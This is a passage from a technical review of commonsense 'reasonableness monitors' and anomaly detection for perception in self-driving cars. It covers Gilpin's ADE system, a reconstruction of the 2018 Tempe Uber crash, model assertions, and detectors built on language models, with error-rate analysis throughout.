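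Some verbs need two primitives. In "Lisa kicked the ball", Lisa applies a force and the ball then moves. The program cannot work this out, so Gilpin listed certain verbs by hand as PROPEL followed by MOVE. This made the explanation longer but did not affect the verdict. Jamie Macbeth, a co-author of the 2018 paper, has continued to study such combinations. In *Novel Primitive Decompositions for Real-World Physical Reasoning*, Zhou, Duah and Macbeth (2022) hope that these combinations will help systems that learn language while exploring the world.

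### Replacing the rules

The first monitor worked only on captions. In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) put its data and rules into standard formats so that an engineer could replace them and reuse the monitor for another task.

In this version, the program stores each description as triples in RDF, a standard format for data on the web. For "a wall crossing the street", the subject is the wall, the object is the street and the action is MOVE. The rules are written in AIR, a language designed to work with RDF. AIR's reasoning program records which rules led to each conclusion, and the monitor builds its explanation from that record.

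Gilpin and Kagal's second task was checking a self-driving car's plans. The possible actions are now driving manoeuvres such as yielding, stopping and turning, and the context includes traffic lights and pedestrians. The rules come from the Massachusetts driver's manual. Gilpin wrote a script that flagged sentences containing words such as "if" and "because", which produced 221 candidate rules, and she cut these to 90 by hand. The rules needed vary by location. For example, Massachusetts allows drivers to turn right at a red light, but it is forbidden at most intersections in the Boston area.

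Under one rule, a car with a pedestrian in its path is not complying with the safe-driving policy. Combined with the other rules that apply, this produces the explanation that moving is unreasonable because there is a pedestrian in the road. The rule appears twice in the thesis, once with its outcomes reversed, so that the car complies only if a pedestrian is in its way. This is probably a slip in the printed version. It shows that a monitor needs debugging too, but the mistake is easier to spot than a faulty parameter in a network because anyone can read the rule.

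### How often it was right

Gilpin had no deployed network to attach the monitor to, so she wrote 50 reasonable and 50 unreasonable descriptions herself, drawing on interviews with potential customers. The descriptions averaged 4.47 words and used 57 different words in total, including 14 verbs. Of the 100 descriptions, 23 contained prepositional phrases.

The monitor judged 82 correctly, whereas guessing would have got about 50 right. Gilpin traced each of the 18 mistakes to its source:

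| Mistake | Caused by ConceptNet | Caused by the parser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a reasonable description | 8 | 2 | 10 of 50 |
| Accepted an unreasonable description | 6 | 2 | 8 of 50 |

Gilpin could do this because the parser, the knowledge base and the rules have separate jobs, like the adders and multipliers in de Kleer and Williams's circuit, so a person can find out which one went wrong. The accuracy figure deserves less weight. The same person wrote the sentences and chose the categories, and the vocabulary was tiny, so the monitor would probably do worse on new captions.

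It also judged all 24 driving cases correctly. These were every combination of four traffic-light conditions (red, yellow, green or no light), three manoeuvres and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. Gilpin notes that a perfect score is unsurprising with so few combinations, and expects that a working vehicle would need more complex rules. The test shows that the rules matched her own labels, but it did not cover cyclists, roadworks or a broken traffic light.

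Gilpin recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to rate 40 explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half the explanations concerned captions and half concerned driving, with equal numbers of reasonable and unreasonable verdicts. The average rating was 3.94, and every explanation averaged above 3.5. Raters slightly preferred explanations of reasonable verdicts and of captions, but neither difference was statistically significant.

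The rating of 3.94 measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. It doesn't show whether the explanations help anyone make better decisions. Gilpin reports no comparison between explanations of correct and mistaken verdicts, so the rating might mean only that the sentences were clear. If people found the explanation of a wrong verdict just as convincing, the monitor could do harm by leading them to accept that verdict.

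### The hamburger that could walk

Gilpin's example of a ConceptNet failure is the caption "a hamburger crossing the street". The monitor accepted it, explaining that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own. It had followed two links:

- (hamburger, IsA, food)
- (food, IsA, animal)

Gilpin says the reasoning is sound but the verdict is wrong. If every hamburger is food and all food is an animal, then a hamburger is an animal. The error is in the second triple, because only some food is or was an animal, and a triple can't express "some". A person might accept the triple on its own, but a program that chains triples together treats it as true of all food. The same mistake appears in the penguin example, where the monitor described food as an animal that lives in the refrigerator.

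Errors like this are to be expected given how ConceptNet was built. *Evolution of Ideas* (2012) reported that the version at that time had around 560,000 relations between 320,000 concepts, and warned that contributions from volunteers around the world made it more prone to noise. ConceptNet's designers also had aims other than strict logic. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) describes it as covering a wide range of everyday knowledge in an easy-to-use format, whereas its older rival Cyc standardises facts for efficient logical reasoning. *Understanding Substructures in Commonsense Relations in ConceptNet* (2022) names these two as the only commonsense knowledge bases its authors know of, so Gilpin had few to choose from. Her thesis reports that other researchers had significant difficulties using Cyc to process language.

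This particular mistake is easy to repair because the explanation contains the statement "A hamburger is an animal." An engineer who reads that would know what to look for, and deleting the link from "food" to "animal" would correct the verdict. But people have little reason to read explanations of captions that the monitor has accepted.

### What the monitor would miss

In *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, Gilpin (2019) did not validate the monitor on captions written by a real network. She considered using COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, but noted that captioning networks often make plausible mistakes, such as writing "a woman" when the photograph shows a man with a dog. A commonsense check cannot detect these mistakes. She acknowledges that checking a caption against its photograph is a much harder problem than the one she solved.

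Real captions would also be hard for the parser. Gilpin's thesis includes a parse of one that describes a man looking at his cellphone while standing next to a motorcycle. The caption has 12 words, nearly three times the average in her test. Its main verb is "looks", and the monitor does not use Schank's primitive for directing one's attention. Many captions describe where things are and involve no action. The monitor could not assess "an elephant in the sky", Gilpin's other example of an absurd output, because the phrase has no verb.

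The categories also allow some absurd actions. "A dog walking a lamp-post" would probably pass, because they allow an animal to MOVE an object. To reject it, the monitor would need to distinguish taking something for a walk from pushing it along.

The program can also reject an accurate caption of an ordinary scene. If it reads "crosses" as MOVE and a bridge as an object, it has to reject "A bridge crosses the river." The word has a different sense for bridges than for pedestrians. The 2020 study of ConceptNet contrasts ConceptNet on this point with WordNet, a lexical database that focuses on words and their senses.

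Gilpin acknowledges that a yes-or-no verdict is too crude. A mailbox crossing the street is more absurd than a laptop falling off a desk, but the monitor gives "a laptop moves" the same verdict unless the caption adds context. She was working on a score based on GloVe, which represents words as lists of numbers so that a program can measure the distance between them. A score would let users decide how absurd an output must be before it triggers an alarm.

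The monitor can also catch errors by checking an object's measurements as well as its label. In her defence slides, Gilpin applies it to labels from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data in which each labelled object has measurements. The monitor accepts an adult pedestrian 1.64 metres tall and, in an example with a planted error, rejects a traffic cone for being too tall. Traffic cones are ordinary on roads, so the label alone would have given no reason to reject it. ConceptNet was not much use for checking heights. Its facts about adults included that they are animals and that they are bigger than children, neither of which gives a height in metres.

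### The case for checking only the output

Gilpin's main argument is that the monitor is practical because it needs only one output from the network. Many other methods of explanation need access to the network and some knowledge of how it works. An engineer who buys a vision system may have neither, since the manufacturer may keep the design secret. Without them, the engineer can't use concept bottlenecks or gradient-based heat maps, and even LIME has to run the network many times.

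She and Kagal add that monitoring should not be invasive. The monitor sits outside a system that mostly works and is meant to improve it slightly by catching rare mistakes that the training data did not prepare the system for. The monitor cannot make the network's own predictions worse, but a false alarm could still lead the car to ignore something real.

This kind of monitor is also easier to move from one system to another. If a manufacturer replaces its vision network with a newer one that produces the same kind of captions, the monitor still works, whereas a study of what individual units do would have to be repeated. Adapting the monitor to a different task takes more work. Gilpin notes that someone may have to write a new parser by hand, as well as new rules.

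However, the monitor does not locate the fault, so in Gilpin's terms it provides a justification rather than an explanation. A network might report a walking mailbox because of a reflection on the lens, because people mislabelled some of its training pictures, or because it represents a mailbox and a person in a blue coat similarly. These causes need different remedies, but the monitor would print the same sentence for each.

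### If one caption in a hundred is absurd

Half of Gilpin's test descriptions were unreasonable. A network that was worth deploying would produce far fewer, and this changes what an alarm means.

In the test, the monitor caught 42 of the 50 unreasonable descriptions (84 per cent) and wrongly rejected 10 of the 50 reasonable ones (20 per cent). Suppose that these rates hold in use and that a share p of the network's outputs is unreasonable. The share of alarms that are correct is then

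0.84p / (0.84p + 0.20(1 − p)).

For 10,000 captions, this gives:

| Share of captions that are unreasonable | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the test) | 4,200 | 1,000 | 81% |
| 10% | 840 | 1,800 | 32% |
| 1% | 84 | 1,980 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

Assuming that 1 per cent of captions are unreasonable, only about one in 25 of the monitor's alarms would be correct. Its overall accuracy would be 80 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for a program that approved every caption. The error rates are rough because each comes from only 50 descriptions. The true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent, but even at 11 per cent, only about 7 per cent of alarms would be correct. It also matters little which error is more common, since swapping the two rates would raise the share of correct alarms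 only from 4 to 5 per cent.

Whether this is good enough depends on how the alarms are used. If a car's vision system produced one caption a second, the monitor would raise about 700 false alarms an hour, too many for the car to brake or discard what it had seen each time. The monitor would be more useful to an engineer looking for faults after a test drive. If she read only the captions it rejected, she would have to read about 25 to find each absurd one, instead of about 100, although she would miss 16 per cent of the absurd captions.

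For half of all alarms to be correct at the 1 per cent level, the monitor could wrongly reject only about one in 120 reasonable captions, but it now rejects one in five. Better knowledge would help, and researchers have since tried using a language model in place of ConceptNet. Even without the mistakes that Gilpin traced to ConceptNet, though, the parser would cause errors in 4 per cent of both reasonable and unreasonable descriptions, and four out of five alarms would still be false. To do much better, the car would need independent evidence about the same scene, for example from a second sensor that could confirm whether anything was crossing the street.

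## How can explanations locate the faulty part of a larger system?

Besides cameras, a self-driving car often carries lidar, a sensor that measures distances with pulses of laser light. If the two disagree about what is in the road, at least one is wrong, and the car has to decide which to rely on. Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), the system that gives Gilpin's thesis its title, decides by comparing the reasons behind each output. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) describes these symbolic reasons as a debugging language.

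The explanations are mainly for the machine's own use. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) distinguishes internal explanations, which subsystems pass to each other, from system explanations, which a program assembles from the internal ones for people to read.

### A committee of subsystems

Gilpin modelled ADE on human committees, whose members can notice and correct one another's bad work. Her simplified car has three subsystems: vision, lidar and tactics, which covers braking, steering and power. ADE works in three steps:

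1. It translates each subsystem's output into a symbolic description, such as "a large moving object nearby".
2. A reasonableness monitor judges each description by that subsystem's own rules. One tactics rule is that a fast car should not stop suddenly.
3. A synthesizer looks for conflicts between the results and settles them. If it finds none, it prints a summary.

When a monitor finds an output unreasonable, the car should give that output less weight but not discard it. If a vision system labels the same object first as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, the labels are unreliable, but they are still evidence that something is there.

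The synthesizer settles conflicts using an ordered list of priorities: passenger safety, passengers' perception of safety, comfort and efficiency. An engineer has to write this list and the rules for each priority. Gilpin implemented only the passenger safety priority.

### What counts as a threat

Let x be an object and s a moment in the drive. Written more compactly than in the thesis, Gilpin's definition of a threat is

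threat(x, s) ⇔ moving(x, s) ∧ near(x, car, s) ∧ large(x, s).

Passenger safety compares s with the next moment, t:

[v(s) = v(t)] ∧ ¬∃x [threat(x, s) ∨ threat(x, t)] ⇒ safe(passenger).

Here v is a rough description of the car's speed and direction, such as "fast and straight". The passenger is safe if this description does not change and there is no threat at either moment.

The synthesizer builds a goal tree by working backwards from "passenger is safe" to the facts that would establish it. At both moments, every object must be either not moving, not near, or not large. If an object is moving, near and large at either moment, the goal fails, and the program can give that object as the reason. A person can also ask what would have changed the verdict.

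Because the definitions are readable, their weaknesses are easy to find. Under them, a lorry broken down in the car's lane is not a threat because it isn't moving, and a small child may not count as large. The first priority covers pedestrians only as a danger to the people inside the car.

### Rebuilding the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the preliminary accident report, the car's software classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran ADE on the resulting log.

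Gilpin set some of the evidence by hand. CARLA could not simulate a pedestrian walking with a bicycle, so she added noise to the lidar data to make the detected object as long as a bicycle. She also supplied the changing vision labels herself instead of taking them from a network. ADE then produced these results:

| Subsystem | Description | Monitor's verdict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | A vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in the same place | Unreasonable | Discount the labels |
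| Lidar | A large moving object | Reasonable | Avoid the object |
| Tactics | Fast and straight for the last 10 seconds | Reasonable | Proceed |

The lidar and tactics recommendations conflict. The lidar detects a large, moving object nearby, so the passenger-safety goal fails and the synthesizer follows the lidar recommendation. It prints an explanation that the car should veer and slow down, because the car is going too fast to stop suddenly and the lidar data are a strong reason to avoid the object.

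A person can trace every step of this reasoning. But the inputs already contained the conflict that ADE was supposed to find, so the test shows only that the rules give the intended answer in this case.

### What had gone wrong in the real car

The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, gives a different account of which sensor was confused. The labels that kept changing came from the lidar, after a first detection by radar:

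| Seconds before impact | Sensor and label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
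| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | In the car's path |

The woman is not visible in the camera recordings until about two seconds before impact. The reconstruction therefore attributes the unstable labels to the wrong subsystem, and if ADE had received the real labels, it might have discounted the lidar. Gilpin's threat rule could still have worked, because it depends on an object's size and movement, not its label. However, Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed, so ADE would have needed its own record of the object's movement.

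Discarding that history was a flaw in path prediction, which is not one of ADE's three subsystems. The NTSB also found faults outside the sensors. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had programmed it to wait one second before braking in case of a false alarm. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, and the operator was looking down while a television show streamed on their phone. These faults illustrate a problem Davis identified in 1982, that a diagnosis can find only the kinds of fault its model allows for.

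ADE's advice against a sudden stop also looks doubtful. Volvo simulated how its standard automatic braking would have responded, assuming ideal sensors. The braking would have started 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how abruptly the software could brake. It would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact, so ADE would have had about three seconds to produce a result after the lidar first detected the pedestrian. Gilpin analysed the log after the simulation, so the analysis doesn't show whether ADE would have been fast enough.

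### Planting errors in driving data

For a larger test, Gilpin used nuScenes, the driving dataset on which she had also tried single monitors. People had already checked its labels, so she had to add the errors herself. She altered half the objects in each frame, either replacing the label or changing the object's size by a random amount of up to two standard deviations.

She compared three versions of ADE on 18,538 labelled objects and averaged the results of 10 runs. The first version had no synthesizer and reported every subsystem error. The second always prioritized one arbitrarily chosen subsystem, and the third used the safety priority.

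| Version | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| One preferred subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety priority more than halved wrong verdicts, from about 2,670 to 1,205 per run. With this many objects, the difference is too large to be chance. Both kinds of mistake fell, so the improvement did not come merely from raising more alarms.

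These percentages are shares of all the objects, half of which were altered, so the error rates within each half are twice as high. The version with the safety priority missed 3.4 per cent of the altered objects and wrongly flagged 9.6 per cent of the others. If only 1 per cent of a real network's outputs were wrong and these rates still held, there would be about ten false alarms for every correct one, compared with about 16 without the synthesizer. This improvement would help an engineer reviewing recordings, but it would not make the alarms reliable enough to control a car.

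A real network's mistakes might also be harder to detect. Random relabelling can turn a car into a pedestrian, which a size check easily catches, but a real network is more likely to confuse things of similar size. Gilpin looked for a trained nuScenes network whose errors she could use, but could not find one. The scores also measure only whether ADE detected an error, not whether it identified the right subsystem.

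One of the printed explanations shows a more serious problem. In her thesis, Gilpin relabelled an adult pedestrian as a traffic cone, and ADE rejected the label because the object was too tall. It then added that it was ignoring objects detected to the right, even though the pedestrian was there. This contradicts Gilpin's principle that the car should give a doubtful output less weight without disregarding it.

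### Checks that need little knowledge of the world

A program with no information about bicycles could have detected the changing labels in Tempe. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) develops checks of this kind. A model assertion is a short function that examines a network's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious the apparent error is, with 0 meaning no error found. Each assertion in the paper took at most 60 lines of code.

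They ran six assertions on the outputs of real networks, then checked 50 random alarms from each by hand:

| Assertion | What triggers it | Alarms where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and soon returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present too briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three detected vehicles overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Camera and lidar detections do not match | 98% |
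| News | The same face in a television scene changes identity, gender or hair colour | 100% |
| ECG | A heart-rhythm label changes and changes back within 30 seconds | 100% |

Unlike Gilpin's results, these come from mistakes that networks actually made, at the rate they made them. But that rate was probably high. The street-video network was trained on still images and scored only 34.4 out of 100 on a standard measure of detection, and the television recordings were known to be problematic. With a better network, a larger share of the alarms would probably be false.

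Some of the errors the assertions caught had higher confidence than about 94 per cent of the network's detections. A monitor that flags only low-confidence detections would miss these. But Kang and colleagues measured how many alarms were correct, not how many errors the assertions missed. If a network reported a walking mailbox in every frame and the lidar detected an object in the same place, none of these checks would raise an alarm. ADE could flag the report as unreasonable because mailboxes do not walk.

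A mismatch between camera and lidar doesn't show which is wrong, just as the first symptom in de Kleer and Williams's circuit left several possible faults. When an object's label keeps changing, Kang and colleagues suggest using the most common one. In Tempe, that label would have been wrong because the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian.

Even without locating the fault, assertions can help repair a network by identifying images for further training. In Kang and colleagues' method, people first label a random sample of the images that made assertions fire. After retraining, the method measures how much less often each assertion fires, then selects more images from the assertions with the largest reductions, favouring the most serious cases. It reserves a quarter of the labelling budget for random choices among the assertions. On the street video, the method reached a target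 score with 40 per cent fewer labels than choosing images at random or by the network's uncertainty.

The program can also supply some labels itself. If a car disappears for one frame, the program can estimate the car's position from the frames before and after. Training on 1,000 street-video frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker assertion, raised the detection score from 34.4 to 49.9 without new human labels. For the nuScenes camera network, using lidar to fill in missing vehicles raised the score from 10.6 to 14.1.

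*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) tested a comparison between camera and lidar on a real vehicle, in a qualitative study of two scenarios. It also describes retraining a network on a flagged scene, after which the system's anomaly monitor stopped flagging that scene. This is weaker evidence of a repair than checking the labels, because the monitor can stop flagging a scene even if the network is still wrong about it.

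### Rules about roads and other drivers

ADE cannot report an obstacle that no sensor has detected, but a human driver can sometimes infer an unseen obstacle when the cars ahead all steer around the same spot. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) put this kind of inference into a logic program in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*.

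One neural network labels what the other cars are doing, such as changing lane or turning. The program then looks for groups of two or more cars that do the same thing close together within 20 seconds. If several change lane at the same place, away from an intersection, it infers an obstacle there, adds it to the perception output and explains why. If a group of cars crosses in front, it infers that the light facing its own car is red. Kimbrell and colleagues report that this corrected missed obstacles and wrong traffic-light colours in CARLA.

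The program assumes that the other cars' behaviour has been labelled correctly, so it resolves any conflict by revising the detected objects. But the network that labels the behaviour can be wrong, and even when it is right, two cars might change lane simply to reach an exit. The method also cannot help on an empty road. To save computation, Kimbrell and colleagues tried running the rules only when the vision network was uncertain, but that would miss the kind of confident error that Kang and colleagues found.

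Scene graphs allow more precise rules than ADE's "near". In *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025), an engineer draws a required arrangement of objects and relations, and a program compares it with a graph of the current scene. The rule could, for example, specify which lane a pedestrian is in. But the check depends on the accuracy of the scene's graph, which may itself come from a neural network. According to the paper, the comparison method is also not yet suitable for use while driving.

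*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) instead learns readable rules for when a perception system is untrustworthy. Such a rule could warn about an output that looks sensible and would pass a commonsense check, but it would not show what was really in the road.

### Testing whether the right part got the blame

An explanation that blames one part of a system implies that the failure would not have happened if that part had worked. Engineers can test this directly in a simulator. *MoDitector* (2025) attributes a dangerous scenario to one module, then reruns the scenario with correct outputs in place of that module's, from that module's first error onward. This prevented the danger in 89.2 per cent of the cases attributed to perception, 89.3 per cent of those attributed to prediction, and all of those attributed to planning or control. The perfect scores are weaker evidence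 that the blame was correct than they appear, because a planner that always makes the safest choice could prevent many crashes that began with another module's mistake.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) used a similar substitution. A simulated car completed all 54 test scenarios safely with perfect perception but only nine with its learned perception module, so the other 45 scenarios failed because of perception. A correction module, trained to estimate what the true situation might be for each perception output, prevented 33 of these failures. In the remaining 12, the perception errors fell outside the range it had learned. This is more direct evidence of usefulness than ADE's detection scores, because it measures whether the car drove safely.

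The first module to behave abnormally may not have caused the failure. In the Tempe crash, the first was the radar, which labelled the woman as a vehicle but did detect her and estimate her speed. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) therefore starts from the failure. It finds the period in which the car broke a safety requirement, lists the modules that behaved abnormally around that time, and looks for the one that best explains the failure, aiming to rule out modules that only passed on an earlier error or compensated for it.

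A successful substitution may not identify the only fault. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the Tempe crash or reduce its severity, and Volvo's simulations suggest that its automatic braking would probably have prevented the crash. A path predictor that kept the woman's tracking history might also have prevented it. Engineers would learn from each substitution one place where they could have prevented the crash, but not whether the other parts were sound.

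## Can a trained model supply the common sense?

Most of the mistakes in Gilpin's test of captions came from gaps and errors in ConceptNet, and ADE could recognise a threat only because she had defined one by hand. Researchers have since tried to get common sense from a trained model instead. A language model's training text covers far more situations than volunteers have entered into ConceptNet. The model can also respond to unusual combinations, such as a mailbox in a hurricane, without a separate rule for each, and an engineer can adapt it to a new task by rewriting a page of instructions. However, the language model is also a black box, like the network it checks.

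### Learning what normally appears together

A monitor from 2022 learns what is normal from pictures alone. Roy, Cobb and colleagues, in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, gave it two layers. The first layer looks at the features that the network computes for an image. For each class, it records the average features μ in the training images and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. A new image with features f then gets a distance from its predicted class:

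d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

The monitor computes a second distance in the same way from the features' integrated-gradients scores. It raises an alarm if either distance is larger than 95 per cent of those in the training data. It can therefore flag an image when the network gives a familiar answer but relies on features in an unusual way, without anyone having to interpret a heat map.

In one test, a network trained on animals and vehicles received pictures of house numbers. When set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the monitor rejected 84 per cent of the house numbers, compared with 73 per cent for an established method that doesn't use attributions. The monitor did better than that method in three of five such comparisons and worse in the other two.

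The second layer checks whether the objects in a picture belong together. One network predicts each object's label from its appearance, and another predicts it from the labels, sizes and positions of the objects around it. The monitor then estimates how likely each label is, given the others. Roy and colleagues tested this on 106,060 artificial images with familiar objects in unusual settings, such as a misplaced elephant. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, appearance alone scored 0.59 and the two networks together scored 0.98.

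This is knowledge of what usually occurs together, which is only part of common sense. The monitor rates an elephant in a living room as improbable because few training pictures show one there. It has no information about what elephants weigh or where they live. It can also learn the same spurious correlations as the network it checks. A monitor trained on cows in fields may flag a correctly labelled cow on a beach and accept a horse in a field that the network has labelled "cow". Roy and colleagues' results suggest this danger. Using the surroundings raised label accuracy from 77 to 98 per cent for objects in ordinary settings, but lowered it from 69 to 30 per cent for misplaced ones.

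### The traffic lights on the truck

When a Tesla followed a truck carrying traffic lights, its display showed a stream of them passing through the car. The vision system correctly recognized the traffic lights, but the car mistakenly treated them as working signals. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls this a semantic anomaly, a misleading combination of familiar things. The paper's monitor checks whether the scene could mislead the car, whereas Gilpin's checked whether an output was reasonable.

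Twice a second, a detector called OWL-ViT, which searches an image for whatever phrases it receives, lists the objects in view and where they are. A program inserts the list into a prompt for text-davinci-003, a language model from OpenAI. The prompt has the model answer four questions about each object:

- Is it common to see while driving?
- Can it influence the vehicle's behaviour?
- Can the vehicle drive safely in its presence?
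- Can it cause unpredictable or unsafe manoeuvres?

The model then classifies each object, and finally the whole scene, as normal or anomalous. The prompt includes a worked example in which a pedestrian carries a bright green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.

Elhafsi and colleagues tested the monitor in the CARLA simulator with trucks carrying traffic lights, stop signs pictured on billboards, and strange objects such as a boat in the next lane. They then repeated the test with correct descriptions in place of the detector's list:

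| Scene | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Anomalies caught, correct descriptions | False alarms, correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on a truck | 84% | 20% | 100% | 6% |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 94% | 14% | 100% | 4% |
| Strange object | 100% | 7% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary traffic lights | None present | 46% | None present | 15% |
| Ordinary stop signs | None present | 9% | None present | 3% |
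| All | 92% | 22% | 100% | 8% |

The detector caused all the misses and nearly two thirds of the false alarms. It often described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard when the scene had no billboard. The language model could do little more than reason sensibly from that false description. Even a true description can be too vague. For example, the model took "house on the sidewalk" to mean that a house was blocking the sidewalk.

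The overall detection rate of 92 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised at least one alarm while it was in view, but they counted false alarms reading by reading. A program that raised independent random alarms on 22 per cent of readings would also catch 92 per cent of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. Better evidence for the monitor comes from comparing it with a rival that flags visually unusual scenes. The rival had almost the same false-alarm rate, 21 per cent, but caught only 48 per cent of the anomalies. The monitor's results with correct descriptions are also much better than random alarms could achieve.

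Another of their tests matters more for debugging a vision network. On ordinary drives, the language model raised an alarm for only 9 per cent of the vision network's detection errors and for 42 per cent of its correct readings. SCOD, a method that estimates the network's own uncertainty, caught 80 per cent of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 46 per cent. A missed car or a mislabelled van usually leaves a list of objects that sounds normal.

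Common sense was also a poor guide to when a network would fail. In a second experiment, a robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while a similar-looking object lay nearby, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86 per cent of these lookalikes and only 16 per cent of unrelated objects, which is close to human judgement. The robot failed in 113 of the 216 trials with a flagged lookalike (52 per cent) and in 23 of the 34 with a lookalike the model had not flagged (68 per cent). It also failed in about 30 per cent of trials with no extra object, sometimes by reaching repeatedly for an empty part of the table. The language model could predict what might confuse a person, but the robot's network often failed for other reasons.

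### A fast check before a slow one

A language model that writes out its reasoning may answer too late, so *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) splits the monitor into two stages.

The fast stage uses a language model to turn a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The program has already stored embeddings e₁, …, e_N from ordinary trips. In its simplest form, it scores a new embedding e by

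s(e) = −max [eᵢ · e / (|eᵢ| |e|)],

where the maximum is over the stored scenes. The fraction measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, so a high score means that the robot has met nothing similar. The program sets the alarm threshold so that 95 per cent of the ordinary scenes fall below it when it compares each with the others.

Sinha and colleagues tested several versions on driving scenes from the earlier CARLA study:

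| Method | Input | Anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet embeddings | Correct list of objects | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings | Correct list of objects | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-4, direct answer | Detector's list | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, written reasoning | Image | 89% | 10% |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% |

The comparison favors the first two rows because they used perfect descriptions. Still, a small model that compares scenes with past experience did about as well as a much larger one that reasoned about them. On a computer small enough for a drone, an MPNet embedding took 0.03 seconds and a Mistral embedding took 0.32 seconds. Over an internet connection, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to write out its reasoning, and GPT-4 took almost 19. In Tempe, a monitor would have had about three seconds to respond.

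Like the 2022 monitor, the fast stage mostly detects unfamiliar scenes, so its results depend on what the robot has already seen. When the stored images came only from routes without planted anomalies, the CLIP version's false-alarm rate on the other routes rose from 5 to 57 per cent because it was reacting to new scenery. Sinha and colleagues report that changes in appearance did not affect the versions that used text.

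An alarm from the fast stage triggers the slow stage, where a larger language model decides whether the oddity is dangerous and which fallback to choose. Given written descriptions of unusual air taxi flights, GPT-4, writing out its reasoning, called for a fallback in 89 per cent of the dangerous cases and 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, was right 52 per cent of the time.

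Meanwhile, the robot follows a path that keeps its fallbacks within reach for the longest time the answer could take. In 500 simulated drone flights, this planner always reached the landing site that the language model chose, while a planner that ignored the delay reached it in 23 per cent. The simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds, but both GPT models took longer than that on average in the timing test. On a real drone, keyboard input from the ground triggered the fast stage, and GPT-3.5 correctly decided that the landing could continue.

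If one scene in a hundred were anomalous, about one in six of the Mistral version's alarms would be correct. That rate is tolerable if a false alarm slows a drone for a few seconds, but not if it makes a car brake hard.

### Knowing why something is odd without noticing it

Simulated trucks and elephants are easier to recognise than many real oddities. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, used 12 real scenes that driving systems had mishandled. They gave a description of each to four language models, which returned these confidence scores for "anomaly" in three of the scenes:

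| Scene | Mixtral 8x7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck carrying traffic lights | 85% | 60% | 18% | 85% |
| Vehicle with an advertisement showing cyclists | 5% | 10% | 6% | 90% |
| Officer directing traffic by hand | 85% | 5% | 82% | 10% |

The 5 per cent could mean either a low-confidence "anomaly" or a high-confidence "normal". Either way, the models disagreed widely about the same descriptions. Loukas and colleagues report no results for ordinary scenes, so a program that always printed "anomaly" would have scored perfectly. They had also written search phrases for the detector, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", to match these particular cases. The results are therefore weak evidence that a language model would catch an oddity nobody had described in advance.

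A stricter test is CAVE, a set of 361 real photographs and screenshots from Reddit, 309 of which contain something odd. Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025) asked eight vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, to describe anything odd in the images. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of reported oddities that are real with the share of real oddities that the model reports. If there are twelve real oddities and a model reports ten, six of them correctly, it scores 55 per cent.

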